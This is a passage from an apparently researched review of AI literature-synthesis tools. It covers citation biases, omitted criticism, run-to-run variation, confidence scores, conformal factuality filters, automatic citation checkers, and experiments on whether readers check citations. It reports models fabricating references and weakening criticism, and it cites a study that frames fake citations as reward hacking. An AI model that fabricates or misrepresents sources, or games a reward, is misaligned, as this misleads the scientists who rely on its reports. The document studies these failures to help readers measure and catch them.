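AI tools do not miss papers at random, so the papers they find are not a fair sample. Liu, Jin and colleagues compared the included studies that at least one chatbot cited with those that none did. The cited studies had a median of 195 participants, against 97 for the others. They were also newer and more highly cited in the literature, but when the researchers adjusted for the other factors, only size clearly mattered. Each doubling of the number of participants raised the odds that a chatbot cited the study by 50%.

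A preference for large trials does limited harm when the question is about an average effect. Suppose a tool finds 10 trials with 400 participants each and misses 15 trials with 40 each. Its sensitivity is only 40%, but it covers 4,000 of the 4,600 participants. The preference does more harm when the question is about rare diseases, children, or any group that researchers have studied only in small trials.

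Models that answer from memory tend to cite famous, open-access papers. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and examined the ones that existed. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of these papers were open access, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of the literature overall. The median cited paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100. The prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, which partly explains the high citation counts. The share of open-access papers is harder to attribute to the prompts, although famous papers may be open access more often than obscure ones.

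Search seems to weaken the preference for free papers. In the test by Liu, Jin and colleagues, 56% of the cited studies and 45% of the missed ones were open access, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A search tool can find a paywalled paper through its abstract, unless the tool's collection holds only open-access papers, as OpenScholar's does. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) states that AI-generated reviews rely exclusively on papers accessible online, so readers can expect gaps in fields where important older books or printed reports are not available online.

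### Authors' gender and country

*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) tested whether the gender of authors' names affects which papers a model selects. The study took real reference lists from 660 articles in 22 fields, replaced the authors' names with clearly male or female ones, and asked four models to pick the most relevant papers. Each paper appeared under both kinds of name, so its content could not explain a difference. When the list had equal numbers of men and women, no model showed a bias. When the numbers were unequal, GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often than their share of the list. Most of the models also favoured whichever gender was in the majority, most clearly when men were in the majority and the list had at least 30 papers.

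These are older models, and the experiment covers only the selection step. A developer could remove this bias by hiding authors' names from the model while it ranks papers.

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to name 50 important scholars in each of four branches of AI. More reassuringly, they found no evidence that the models favoured men, white scholars or people in developed countries. But they compared the answers with their own list of scholars, which they based partly on citation counts. If citations in the field already favour some groups, a model could reproduce that imbalance exactly and appear unbiased.

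Omissions may affect research about poorer countries more than research by authors from those countries. Naser describes a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which four models fabricated more than 80% of their references when the prompt mentioned a lower-income country. The tools that search would fabricate far fewer references, but the result suggests that models contain less information about research on these countries to guide a search.

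### Criticism that goes missing

A synthesis can also leave out disagreement. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to write replacements, with suitable references, based on the surrounding text. Another model then classified each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

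In the human versions, 19% of the sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' versions. When the original sentence was contrasting, the models kept the contrast only 35% to 51% of the time and wrote a supporting sentence instead 12% to 31% of the time. The same tendency appeared in ratings by a second automatic judge and a group of human annotators.

Overall, the models cited papers that were more popular than those the human authors cited. When the models did write a contrasting sentence, they cited papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose for such sentences. Critical work on a claim is often recent, so a reader may get the famous paper without the later one that failed to replicate it. But the models rarely cited the authors' collaborators, so they could bring in work from outside a scientist's usual circle.

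Most of this experiment tested answers from memory, but GPT-5.1's tone was essentially unchanged when it could search the web. Better search alone may therefore not bring back the missing criticism. *DeepTRACE* found one-sided answers in deep-research tools, which fits this pattern, although many of its questions invited such answers. A reader can partly compensate by asking a separate question, such as which studies failed to find the effect, and checking whether new papers turn up.

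### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that readers should no longer rely on because of serious error or misconduct. A synthesis that cites a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction leaves out what readers most need to know about it. A citation check won't catch this, since the paper exists and may support the claim word for word.

There is little evidence on how often chatbots cite retracted trials. In the test by Liu, Jin and colleagues, chatbots cited 143 studies that the Cochrane reviewers had considered and rejected. Only 8 of these were in the category for retracted trials, which also includes withdrawn and unpublished trials, protocols and duplicate reports, so at most 8 were rejected because of a retraction. This is somewhat reassuring, but about 27% of the studies in an average answer were on neither the reviewers' list of included studies nor their list of rejected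 ones, and the researchers did not assess those.

A reader can check for retractions without access to the full text. Publishers normally mark a retracted paper on its web page, and PubMed marks it in search results. Someone looking up a DOI to confirm that a paper exists can check for a retraction notice at the same time.

### How much the list changes between runs

The same question can produce a different set of papers each time. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) ran one prompt three times on each of the deep-research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking for research articles on a technique for splitting problems into smaller parts. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared papers divided by the number of distinct papers across both. The average overlap was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. Across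 all nine runs the tools cited 157 papers, and only 3 appeared in every run.

The lists are more similar than these percentages suggest. Two lists of 20 papers that overlap by 31% share nine or ten papers, or about half of each list. Two lists of 30 that overlap by 9% share only five. The prompt also asked for "a number of" articles, so a tool could choose a different sample from a large literature on each run.

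Narrower questions give steadier results. When Liu, Jin and colleagues repeated each prompt four times and compared only the studies that belonged in the Cochrane review, the overlap was 80% for ChatGPT, 61% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. Variation makes a search harder to reproduce, but it helps researchers find more papers. Romanov and Niederer found that combining three runs produced roughly twice as many papers as a single run.

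### Testing a search with known papers

A reader can estimate how much a tool misses without opening any of the papers it cites. One way is to list papers that a good search should find, run the tool without naming them, and count how many appear. If the tool finds 7 of 10, its estimated sensitivity is 70%.

Testing a tool on ten known relevant papers gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity, the share of all relevant papers it finds. If it finds 7 of the 10, its true sensitivity could be from about 35% to 93%. If it finds 21 of 30, the range narrows to about 51% to 85%. Even a tool that finds all ten could have a sensitivity as low as 69%. A poor score is more informative, because a tool that finds only 2 of 10 has almost certainly missed many relevant papers.

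The choice of test papers matters as much as their number. People tend to know the famous papers in their field, and tools find those most easily. If a literature has 20 large trials and 80 small ones, and a tool finds 90% of the large trials and 40% of the small ones, its true sensitivity is 50%, but a test using only well-known large trials would suggest 90%. A better test list includes small studies, older ones, studies that found no effect and papers from less prominent journals. The studies included in a published review are a convenient source, but the tool may have used the same review, so it helps to add a few papers that appeared later or that a colleague suggests.

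When a known paper is missing from the report, the retrieval log may show whether the tool never found it or found it and discarded it. If the tool never found it, the reader can try other search terms. If the tool discarded it, as Elicit did with the 34 studies it screened out, the reader may need to loosen the screening criteria.

### Estimating what two runs missed

Someone new to a field may not know any papers to test with. They can instead run two searches and compare the results, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose the first run finds 60 relevant papers, the second finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The first run caught 30 of the second run's 50 papers, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the relevant papers, there must be 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. In general,

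estimated total = papers in run 1 × papers in run 2 / papers in both.

The two runs found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different papers, so they missed about 20.

The reader first has to remove irrelevant and fabricated papers, which usually requires only titles and abstracts. If each list contained 10 irrelevant papers that the other did not, the estimate would rise to 70 × 60 / 30 = 140. Counting a preprint and its published version as different papers would also inflate the estimate.

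The more serious problem is that two runs of the same tool tend to miss the same papers, because they use the same index and ranking method. This makes the estimate too low, since the calculation assumes that the first run is as likely to find a paper the second run missed as one the second run found. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers, and 100 of them are outside the tool's index. The two runs could find 60 and 50 of the other 100, with 30 in common. The estimate would then be 100 relevant papers, with 20 missed, when the runs had actually missed 120.

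The data from Liu, Jin and colleagues allow a check of the formula against a known total of 442 included studies. Across all runs, ChatGPT cited 303 of these and Claude cited 236, with 212 cited by both. The formula estimates the total as 303 × 236 / 212, or about 337 studies. Together the two chatbots cited 327, so the estimate implies that they missed only 10, when they actually missed 115. Some of this error comes from combining 20 topics, a few of which may have been easy for both chatbots, but even two products from different companies clearly miss many of the same studies.

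For the same reason, a consistent tool can look more complete than it is. Two ChatGPT lists of 20 papers with the overlap that Romanov and Niederer measured imply a total of about 42 papers, while two Gemini lists of 30 imply about 180. Both tools answered the same question, and the nine runs together found 157 papers, so the ChatGPT estimate is too low. ChatGPT's runs agreed more because they drew on a smaller pool of papers.

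The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. If the lists are clean and it suggests that many papers are missing, the search needs more work, but an estimate near zero is little evidence that the search was complete. The second search should be as different from the first as possible. Another AI product may not be different enough, because Elicit, Consensus and Undermind all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar. A keyword search in PubMed or a subject database is a better choice. Lau and Golder made this kind of comparison between Elicit and the original reviews. The reviews contained 70 of the 81 eligible studies that Elicit included, so the reviewers' own searches had an estimated sensitivity of about 86%, below the published 94.5%. By the same calculation, both Elicit and the reviewers missed about 20 eligible studies.

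## Can confidence scores and automatic checkers replace reading the sources?

A reader can use lists of titles alone to estimate how many papers a synthesis missed, but checking whether a cited paper supports a claim normally means reading the paper. Confidence scores, which estimate how likely a claim is to be right, and automatic checkers, which compare a claim with its source, could save some of that reading. Both can sort better claims from worse ones, but a reader needs to know their error rates before relying on either.

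### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 100 claims from AI-written biographies, of which 83 were supported, five were contradicted, and 12 had too little evidence to judge. Mean stated confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, and one of the contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 90%. A reader who sees "83%" beside a claim has little reason to suspect it, although five contradicted claims are too few for a precise estimate.

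Another way is to ask the same question several times and see which claims recur. An invented date will often change from one answer to the next, while a fact the model has learned well will usually stay the same. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested this on 900 questions with five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. For each question they generated one main answer and ten alternatives, split the main answer into claims, and measured how strongly the alternatives supported each claim.

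The best methods had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the topic (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Stated confidence did worse than the best repetition methods. Five alternatives worked nearly as well as ten. When Bouchard and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this kept about 45 correct and 5 incorrect ones, but also discarded about 27 correct ones.

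Repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. It may also be less informative for tools that search, because answers written from the same retrieved pages tend to agree whatever the pages contain. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not those statements are correct.

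### Expected calibration error

A common way to measure whether scores match reality is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the claims into bands by confidence, often ten bands of equal width, as in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). For each band, they take the gap between the mean confidence and the share of claims that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each band:

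ECE = sum over bands of (claims in band / all claims) × |share correct − mean confidence|

Suppose a tool gives 60 claims a confidence of 95% and another 40 a confidence of 75%. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 22 of the second (55%) are correct, then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.75| = 0.17.

On average, the tool overstates its reliability by 17 percentage points. A developer with labelled data can correct this by replacing scores of 95% with 80% and scores of 75% with 55%. This reduces the ECE to zero but doesn't improve the tool's discrimination. A score can also rank claims fairly well and still be useless as a probability. PageRank, one of the methods Bouchard and colleagues tested, treats claims and answers as a network and scores each claim by its position there. It had the highest AUROC for some models and topics, but its ECE was consistently above 0.6.

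Most of their other claim-level scores were moderately calibrated at best, and the ECE was rarely below 0.1. The models wrote these long answers from memory, without citations, and a language model graded them against Wikipedia. The results are therefore only a rough guide to a cited report. The ECE is also an average, so it can be low even when scores in one range are poorly calibrated. A reader who plans to check only claims scored below 90% needs to know the error rate among claims scored 90% or higher.

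### True claims and supported claims

A score can be well calibrated for truth and still mislead a reader about the citation. Fadeeva and colleagues separate the two with a formula, in which a claim is faithful if the retrieved text supports it:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

Suppose an AI tool states a textbook fact but cites a badly chosen source, which has only a 20% chance of supporting it. If the claim is 95% likely to be true when the source supports it and 90% likely when it doesn't, the chance that it is true is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 91%. A displayed score of "91%" is correct for the fact, but a scientist who copies the citation into a manuscript will probably cite a paper that doesn't support her sentence. Conversely, when a tool accurately reports a flawed study, the source supports the claim but the claim may be false.

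Which score is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. Someone learning about a field cares mostly about whether a claim is true, while someone who will cite the papers also needs to know whether they support it. *DualStake* (2026) provides some evidence that models can estimate support better than truth. When agents searched for answers to factual questions, their confidence in the evidence predicted correct answers better than their confidence in the answers themselves, unless the models had extra training. The models were small (3 to 7 billion parameters) and the questions had short answers, so it is unclear whether this holds for commercial tools that write long reports.

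### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which turns confidence scores into a filter with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects a set of answers, splits them into claims and has people label each claim as correct or not. Each claim also gets a score, such as the number of times it recurs in five alternative answers. For each labelled answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the incorrect claims. The developer then sets a final cut-off high enough to do this for slightly more than the target share of those answers.

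With 50 labelled answers and a target of 80%, the developer sorts the 50 cut-offs and takes the 41st lowest. If a new question resembles the labelled ones, its own cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among them. The chance that the 41st is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, or just over 80%. In general, for an error rate α chosen in advance,

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

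The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even a random one, but a poor method makes the filter delete more claims. The guarantee also holds for any definition of "correct", so a developer who labels claims by whether the cited source supports them gets a guarantee about support rather than truth.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers with no incorrect claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter kept around half of the claims. For search questions and mathematics problems, the share rose by only about 15 points, but the filter removed fewer claims, about a quarter and a tenth respectively. The remaining claims are usually less specific. In a paragraph on the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, the filter kept his dates, nationality, occupation and home region, but dropped his party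 and the causes he supposedly campaigned for. A literature synthesis would probably lose details in the same way, including the doses and sample sizes that scientists often want.

The standard guarantee also suits a paragraph better than a long report, because one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as a failure. If errors were independent, each claim in a 100-claim report would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for the whole report to be free of errors 90% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto describe a version that guarantees only that a chosen share of the remaining claims is correct. That would suit a long report better, although it gained them little in their tests.

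More demanding targets also need more labelled answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses 30 in its main experiments. With 30, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single unusual answer can determine how much the filter deletes from every later answer. Any target above about 97% would require deleting everything.

### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

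The guarantee depends on new questions and answers resembling the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a mismatch by setting the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering answers written by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers fell below the target for several scoring methods, most clearly in mathematics. Some methods still met the target but kept far fewer of the correct claims.

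Next, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. Adding similar false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. They therefore recommend reporting how many answers keep at least one claim.

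Their tests assumed that the tool had already found a text that could answer the question, which literature tools often fail to do. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that when the search fails, such methods' assumptions about the evidence no longer hold, and that a stricter threshold can't make an unreliable score reliable. A company that calibrates its filter on cardiology questions can't promise the same error rate for soil chemistry, or for cardiology after it changes the model.

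### How an automatic checker works

An automatic checker looks at the source itself. Designs vary, but most of them go through four steps:

1. **Split the text into claims.** The program separates "Standing desks reduce back pain and sick leave (A)" into one claim about pain and one about sick leave, and attaches citation A to both. If it splits badly, a claim can lose a condition that appears elsewhere in the sentence.
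2. **Fetch the source.** The program opens the cited page or paper. It may get only an abstract, or a login page.
3. **Find the relevant passages.** A long paper may hold the answer in a table or an appendix that the program misses.
4. **Judge the support.** A model compares the claim with the passages and labels it, for example as fully, partly or not supported.

Whether a source supports a claim can depend on one word. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

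Even a perfect checker can't detect a paper that the synthesis omits. It also normally doesn't assess whether a source is good enough, so a claim that accurately reports a weak trial will pass. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses the medical checker SourceCheckup, treats source quality as a separate question that depends on the study's design, its date and the people it covered.

### How well checkers agree with people

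The largest comparison with human judgement comes from a 2024 evaluation of retrieval-augmented systems, reported in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). People and GPT-4o independently labelled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support. Their labels matched for 56% of the pairs, compared with about 34% expected by chance given how often each side used each label. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.33.

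GPT-4o was more lenient than the people, finding no support in 18% of the pairs compared with their 35%. But some of the disagreement came from human error. When another person reassessed 537 pairs, their labels agreed better with GPT-4o's (kappa 0.27) than with the first person's (0.07), though neither agreement was good. On a separate set of topics, where people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%. That may be due as much to the label's influence on people as to its accuracy.

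Checkers can also be too strict. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge citations that human authors had made in computer science papers. It accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct citations when given the abstract and 36% to 38% when given the full text. Every citation it accepted was correct. Choi and colleagues attribute the rejections to a lack of specialist knowledge, for example when the paper and the claim use slightly different terms for the same thing. They tested their own system, CiteGuard, on a different task, finding the paper that belongs in a gap in the text. Its accuracy was 68.1%, close to the human figure of 69.2%, but this doesn't show that it judges support as well as people do.

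Fadeeva and colleagues saw a similar pattern when a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled claims as true, false or unverifiable. About 90% of its "true" labels were right, but only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" labels were. After people reviewed the claims labelled "false" or "unverifiable", overall accuracy on one data set rose from 78% to 91%.

Leung and colleagues tested eight newer models on 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report on 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for instance by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or exaggerating a number. The models caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly 100% of the plainest, but they also rejected many citations that supported the claim. Price didn't predict accuracy, even though the most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

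One overall score isn't enough to compare these models. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B had similar F1 scores for factual support (0.67 and 0.65), a measure that combines two kinds of error: accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. Their published results imply that GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of the supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B caught 98% but wrongly rejected 47%. GPT-5.4-mini would suit a reader who wants to keep as much of a synthesis as possible, and GPT-OSS-120B would suit one who must avoid repeating an error.

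All these pairs come from one artificial document, and planted errors may be easier to catch than the overstatements models make on their own. Across the studies, whether a checker is too strict or too lenient depends on the model, the instructions and the material, so a developer has to measure this for each checker.

Raw agreement with people can also make a checker look better than it is. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an LLM judge of whether citations exist agreed with 96% of 50 hand-checked labels. But 88% of those citations were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have matched only four fewer labels. In the test by Leung and colleagues, only 18.4% of the claims had support, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right 81.6% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-mini's 85%.

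### What gets past the checker

The share of supported claims that a checker wrongly flags matters as much as the share of errors it catches. Suppose that 25 of the 100 claims in a synthesis are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the other 75. It misses 5 unsupported claims and passes 63.75 supported ones, so

unsupported share of the unflagged claims = 5 / (5 + 63.75) = 7.3%.

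The error rate among the unflagged claims is 7.3%, down from 25% before checking. The checker also flags 31.25 claims, of which 11.25 (36%) are correct. A reader who can open the sources, at ten minutes each, can check only the flagged claims in about five hours instead of checking every claim in almost 17. A reader without access has to either delete the flagged claims or use them without verifying them.

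The flags also affect when a claim is worth checking by hand. If reading the source takes ten minutes and exposes 80% of errors, checking an unflagged claim saves time on average only if an error would waste more than about 2.9 hours. For a flagged claim, which has a 64% chance of being unsupported, the threshold is about 20 minutes.

A larger share of the same checker's flags would be false alarms if the synthesis had fewer errors. If only 5 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the checker would flag about 18, and 78% of those flags would be false alarms. Only 1.2% of the unflagged claims would be unsupported, but a reader who kept finding that flagged claims were sound might reasonably stop checking them.

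### Shared mistakes and missing text

The calculation assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors the writer actually makes. If the two models misread papers in the same way, the checker will catch fewer. Suppose 10 of the 25 errors are of a kind the checker also tends to make, such as reading a correlation as a cause, and it catches only 20% of these. It then misses 8 of them and 3 of the other 15, so 11 unsupported claims remain and the error rate is 14.7%, twice as high as before.

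*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models make many of the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. That is a reason to check a report with another company's model, but the benefit may be small. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge the quality of answers, and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Neither of the last two studies tested citations, and some of the shared "errors" may be cases where the human raters disagreed.

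This overlap also limits the value of using several checkers. If two checkers each miss 20% of the errors independently, only 4%, or 1 of the 25, will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 5 will still get through, and the second checker's agreement will make them look confirmed.

The writer and checker won't necessarily make the same mistakes, because judging one claim against one paper is easier than synthesizing many. In Zyskind's study, models usually rejected their own overstatements when they checked each paper separately. Giving the checker the full text instead of the writer's notes probably matters more than switching to a different brand of model.

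But the full text isn't always available. Suppose abstracts don't contain enough information to check 40 of the 100 claims, 10 of those 40 are unsupported, and the checker performs as before on the other 60. If it passes the 40, 13 unsupported claims remain. If it flags them, only 3 remain, but the reader loses 30 supported claims on top of the usual false alarms.

| Checker | Unsupported claims left | Supported claims left | Error rate |
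|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 15% | 5 | 63.75 | 7.3% |
| Same, but shares some of the writer's mistakes | 11 | 63.75 | 14.7% |
| Same, abstracts only, passes unsettled claims | 13 | 68.25 | 16.0% |
| Same, abstracts only, flags unsettled claims | 3 | 38.25 | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's rates in Leung and colleagues' test | 3.5 | 61.3 | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B's rates in the same test | 0.6 | 39.8 | 1.5% |

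A checker that has only the abstract should therefore have a third label, "not settled by the abstract". A scientist can handle a claim with this label differently from one that contradicts its source, for example by asking a colleague for the paper. A checker with access to paywalled papers would be especially useful to readers without it.

### Measuring the checker

A reader who uses an automatic checker has to trust the checker instead of the tool that wrote the synthesis, and somebody has to measure the checker's error rate by reading sources. This still saves work, because one team can do the reading and publish the error rate for thousands of users. The judges in the citation tests described earlier, including the one Onweller and colleagues used, are also checkers, so their error rates need to be measured in the same way.

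Measuring a checker's catch rate precisely requires reading the sources for many claims. Suppose a team finds that a checker catches 40 of 50 unsupported claims. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could be from about 66% to 90%. In the 100-claim example, the error rate after checking would then be between about 4% and 12%. If a quarter of the claims are unsupported, the team has to read the sources for about 200 claims to find those 50.

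The readers also have to label claims carefully. If they mark a sound claim as wrong, the model will look overconfident, and a checker that accepts the claim will seem to have missed an error. In the confidence study with the biographies, automatic grading marked some correct short answers wrong, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by three to four points and made the models look much better calibrated.

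## Do readers check citations, and how do citations affect trust?

Automatic checkers could save readers the work of opening sources, but many readers already don't open them. In experiments, people rarely use citations, but they trust an answer slightly more when it has them. Most participants were members of the public, so the results apply only partly to scientists.

### Relevant and random citations

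In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 users of the survey platform Prolific to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The team randomly assigned participants to see answers with zero, one or five citations. It found the citations by running a web search on each finished answer, so the chatbot hadn't used them. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the team replaced them with web addresses from other people's questions.

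Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance.

According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is thin. In the team's statistical model, citations add 0.39 points, but 0.27 of that is lost when they are random. The remaining gain of about 0.13 is too small for a study of this size to confirm. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations the participant had checked. In that comparison, answers with random citations scored slightly lower than answers without any (7.55 against 7.73), which could also be chance.

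Some of the 0.27-point penalty is probably a chance difference between the two groups of people. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see an address only by hovering over one, which they did for about 10% of the answers. If nobody noticed a mismatch in the other 90%, ratings of the checked answers would have to fall by 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. But checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below cited answers as a whole. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all of these results are less certain than they look.

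### Broken links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They kept the text the same for everyone but randomly varied how the answers looked. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale, and Li and Aral used the average as the trust score.

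Reference links raised trust by 0.09 points compared with the same answers without links. Assignment was random, so the links caused the increase, but it was tiny, about 1.5% of the scale's range.

Participants who saw references also received some damaged ones. On five questions, the damaged version had one broken link, and on two others it had one working link to an irrelevant page. Any other links in the answer still worked, so participants had to try the right one to discover the problem. The damage lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. For broken links, this is good evidence that people either didn't notice or didn't care. For irrelevant pages, the evidence is weak, because an estimate from two questions could miss an effect as large as that of including references at all.

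Li and Aral left two questions out of this comparison because Google's answers to them already contained misused references. The answer on how government policy can fight inflation included measures against deflation and cited an article on that subject. Even so, references clearly raised trust on only three questions, including the one about inflation.

### Displayed uncertainty

Another group saw the answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found web content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours, so the orange highlighting probably accounts for much of the drop. Li and Aral conclude that displaying confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but no participant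 saw an answer with only green highlighting.

Lower trust may have been the right response, since the researchers highlighted claims in orange when they had found conflicting evidence. Participants rated whole answers, so the experiment can't show whether they doubted the right statements. The highlighting also didn't prompt closer reading, as people spent about 5 seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one. References added about 6 seconds.

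### How often people look

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. These figures overstate how often participants read the sources, because seeing a citation's web address counted as a check. Among participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Part of this difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to touch one of five citation numbers than a single one.

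In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed 12 undergraduates using nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The students had to judge whether the answers were accurate, but the instructions didn't mention references. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates for references, at about 22% and 12%.

Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poorer references. Qwen's references, for example, scored 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. Ouyang and Narechania see a possible "trust gap", but satisfaction is a loose measure of trust. A student who asks why leaves change colour can be satisfied with a correct answer even if its reference is poor. The study had only 12 participants, so the differences between chatbots mean little, although the low rates are consistent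 with the other studies.

People check much more when an experiment makes checking easy. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, and a button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

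However, they almost never followed the chatbot's own links, which accounted for about 1% of those pages. People who want to check an answer may skip its citations and search for the answer again. A new search can show whether a claim is true, but not whether the cited paper supports it.

### Do people check the answers that need it?

The chatbot in *The Decision to Verify* gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, chosen at random. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. The wrong answers were plausible, common mistakes that the researchers had picked from search results, so they may have given people little reason for suspicion. But nearly three-quarters of participants checked either every answer or none, so they weren't responding to the chance that a particular answer was wrong.

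People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to check. The study treats this as the effect of prior trust, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake may have reported less trust as a result.

The same problem affects Ding and colleagues' finding that trust was lower when participants had checked the citations. Participants chose when to check, so they may have looked because they already doubted the answer. Seeing an irrelevant web address could also have lowered their trust. They rated their trust after checking, so the data can't separate these explanations. People who had checked a random citation did not rate the chatbot's next answers significantly lower, which is evidence against a lasting loss of trust. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to require a randomly chosen half of the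 participants to check.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers randomised | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 303 Prolific users | Number and relevance of citations | Who checked, and how checking related to trust |
| Li and Aral | 4,927 US adults | References, damaged links, highlighting | How trust related to clicks and reading time |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates | Order of the questions | Hovering, clicking and satisfaction |
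| *The Decision to Verify* | 199 Prolific users | Whether the answer was right, and the chatbot's tone | Who checked, and how checking related to trust and accuracy |

Checking didn't clearly help, either. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. But the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so this result may not hold for claims a reader can settle by opening one paper.

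### How far this applies to scientists

Few scientists took part in these experiments. About 2% of Li and Aral's participants had a doctorate, including roughly 13 people in the group that saw references. References raised trust less among people with a college degree than among people without one, which suggests a smaller effect on scientists. But a degree is a poor measure of how well someone knows the subject, and a chemist reading about sociology may know little more about it than the public does.

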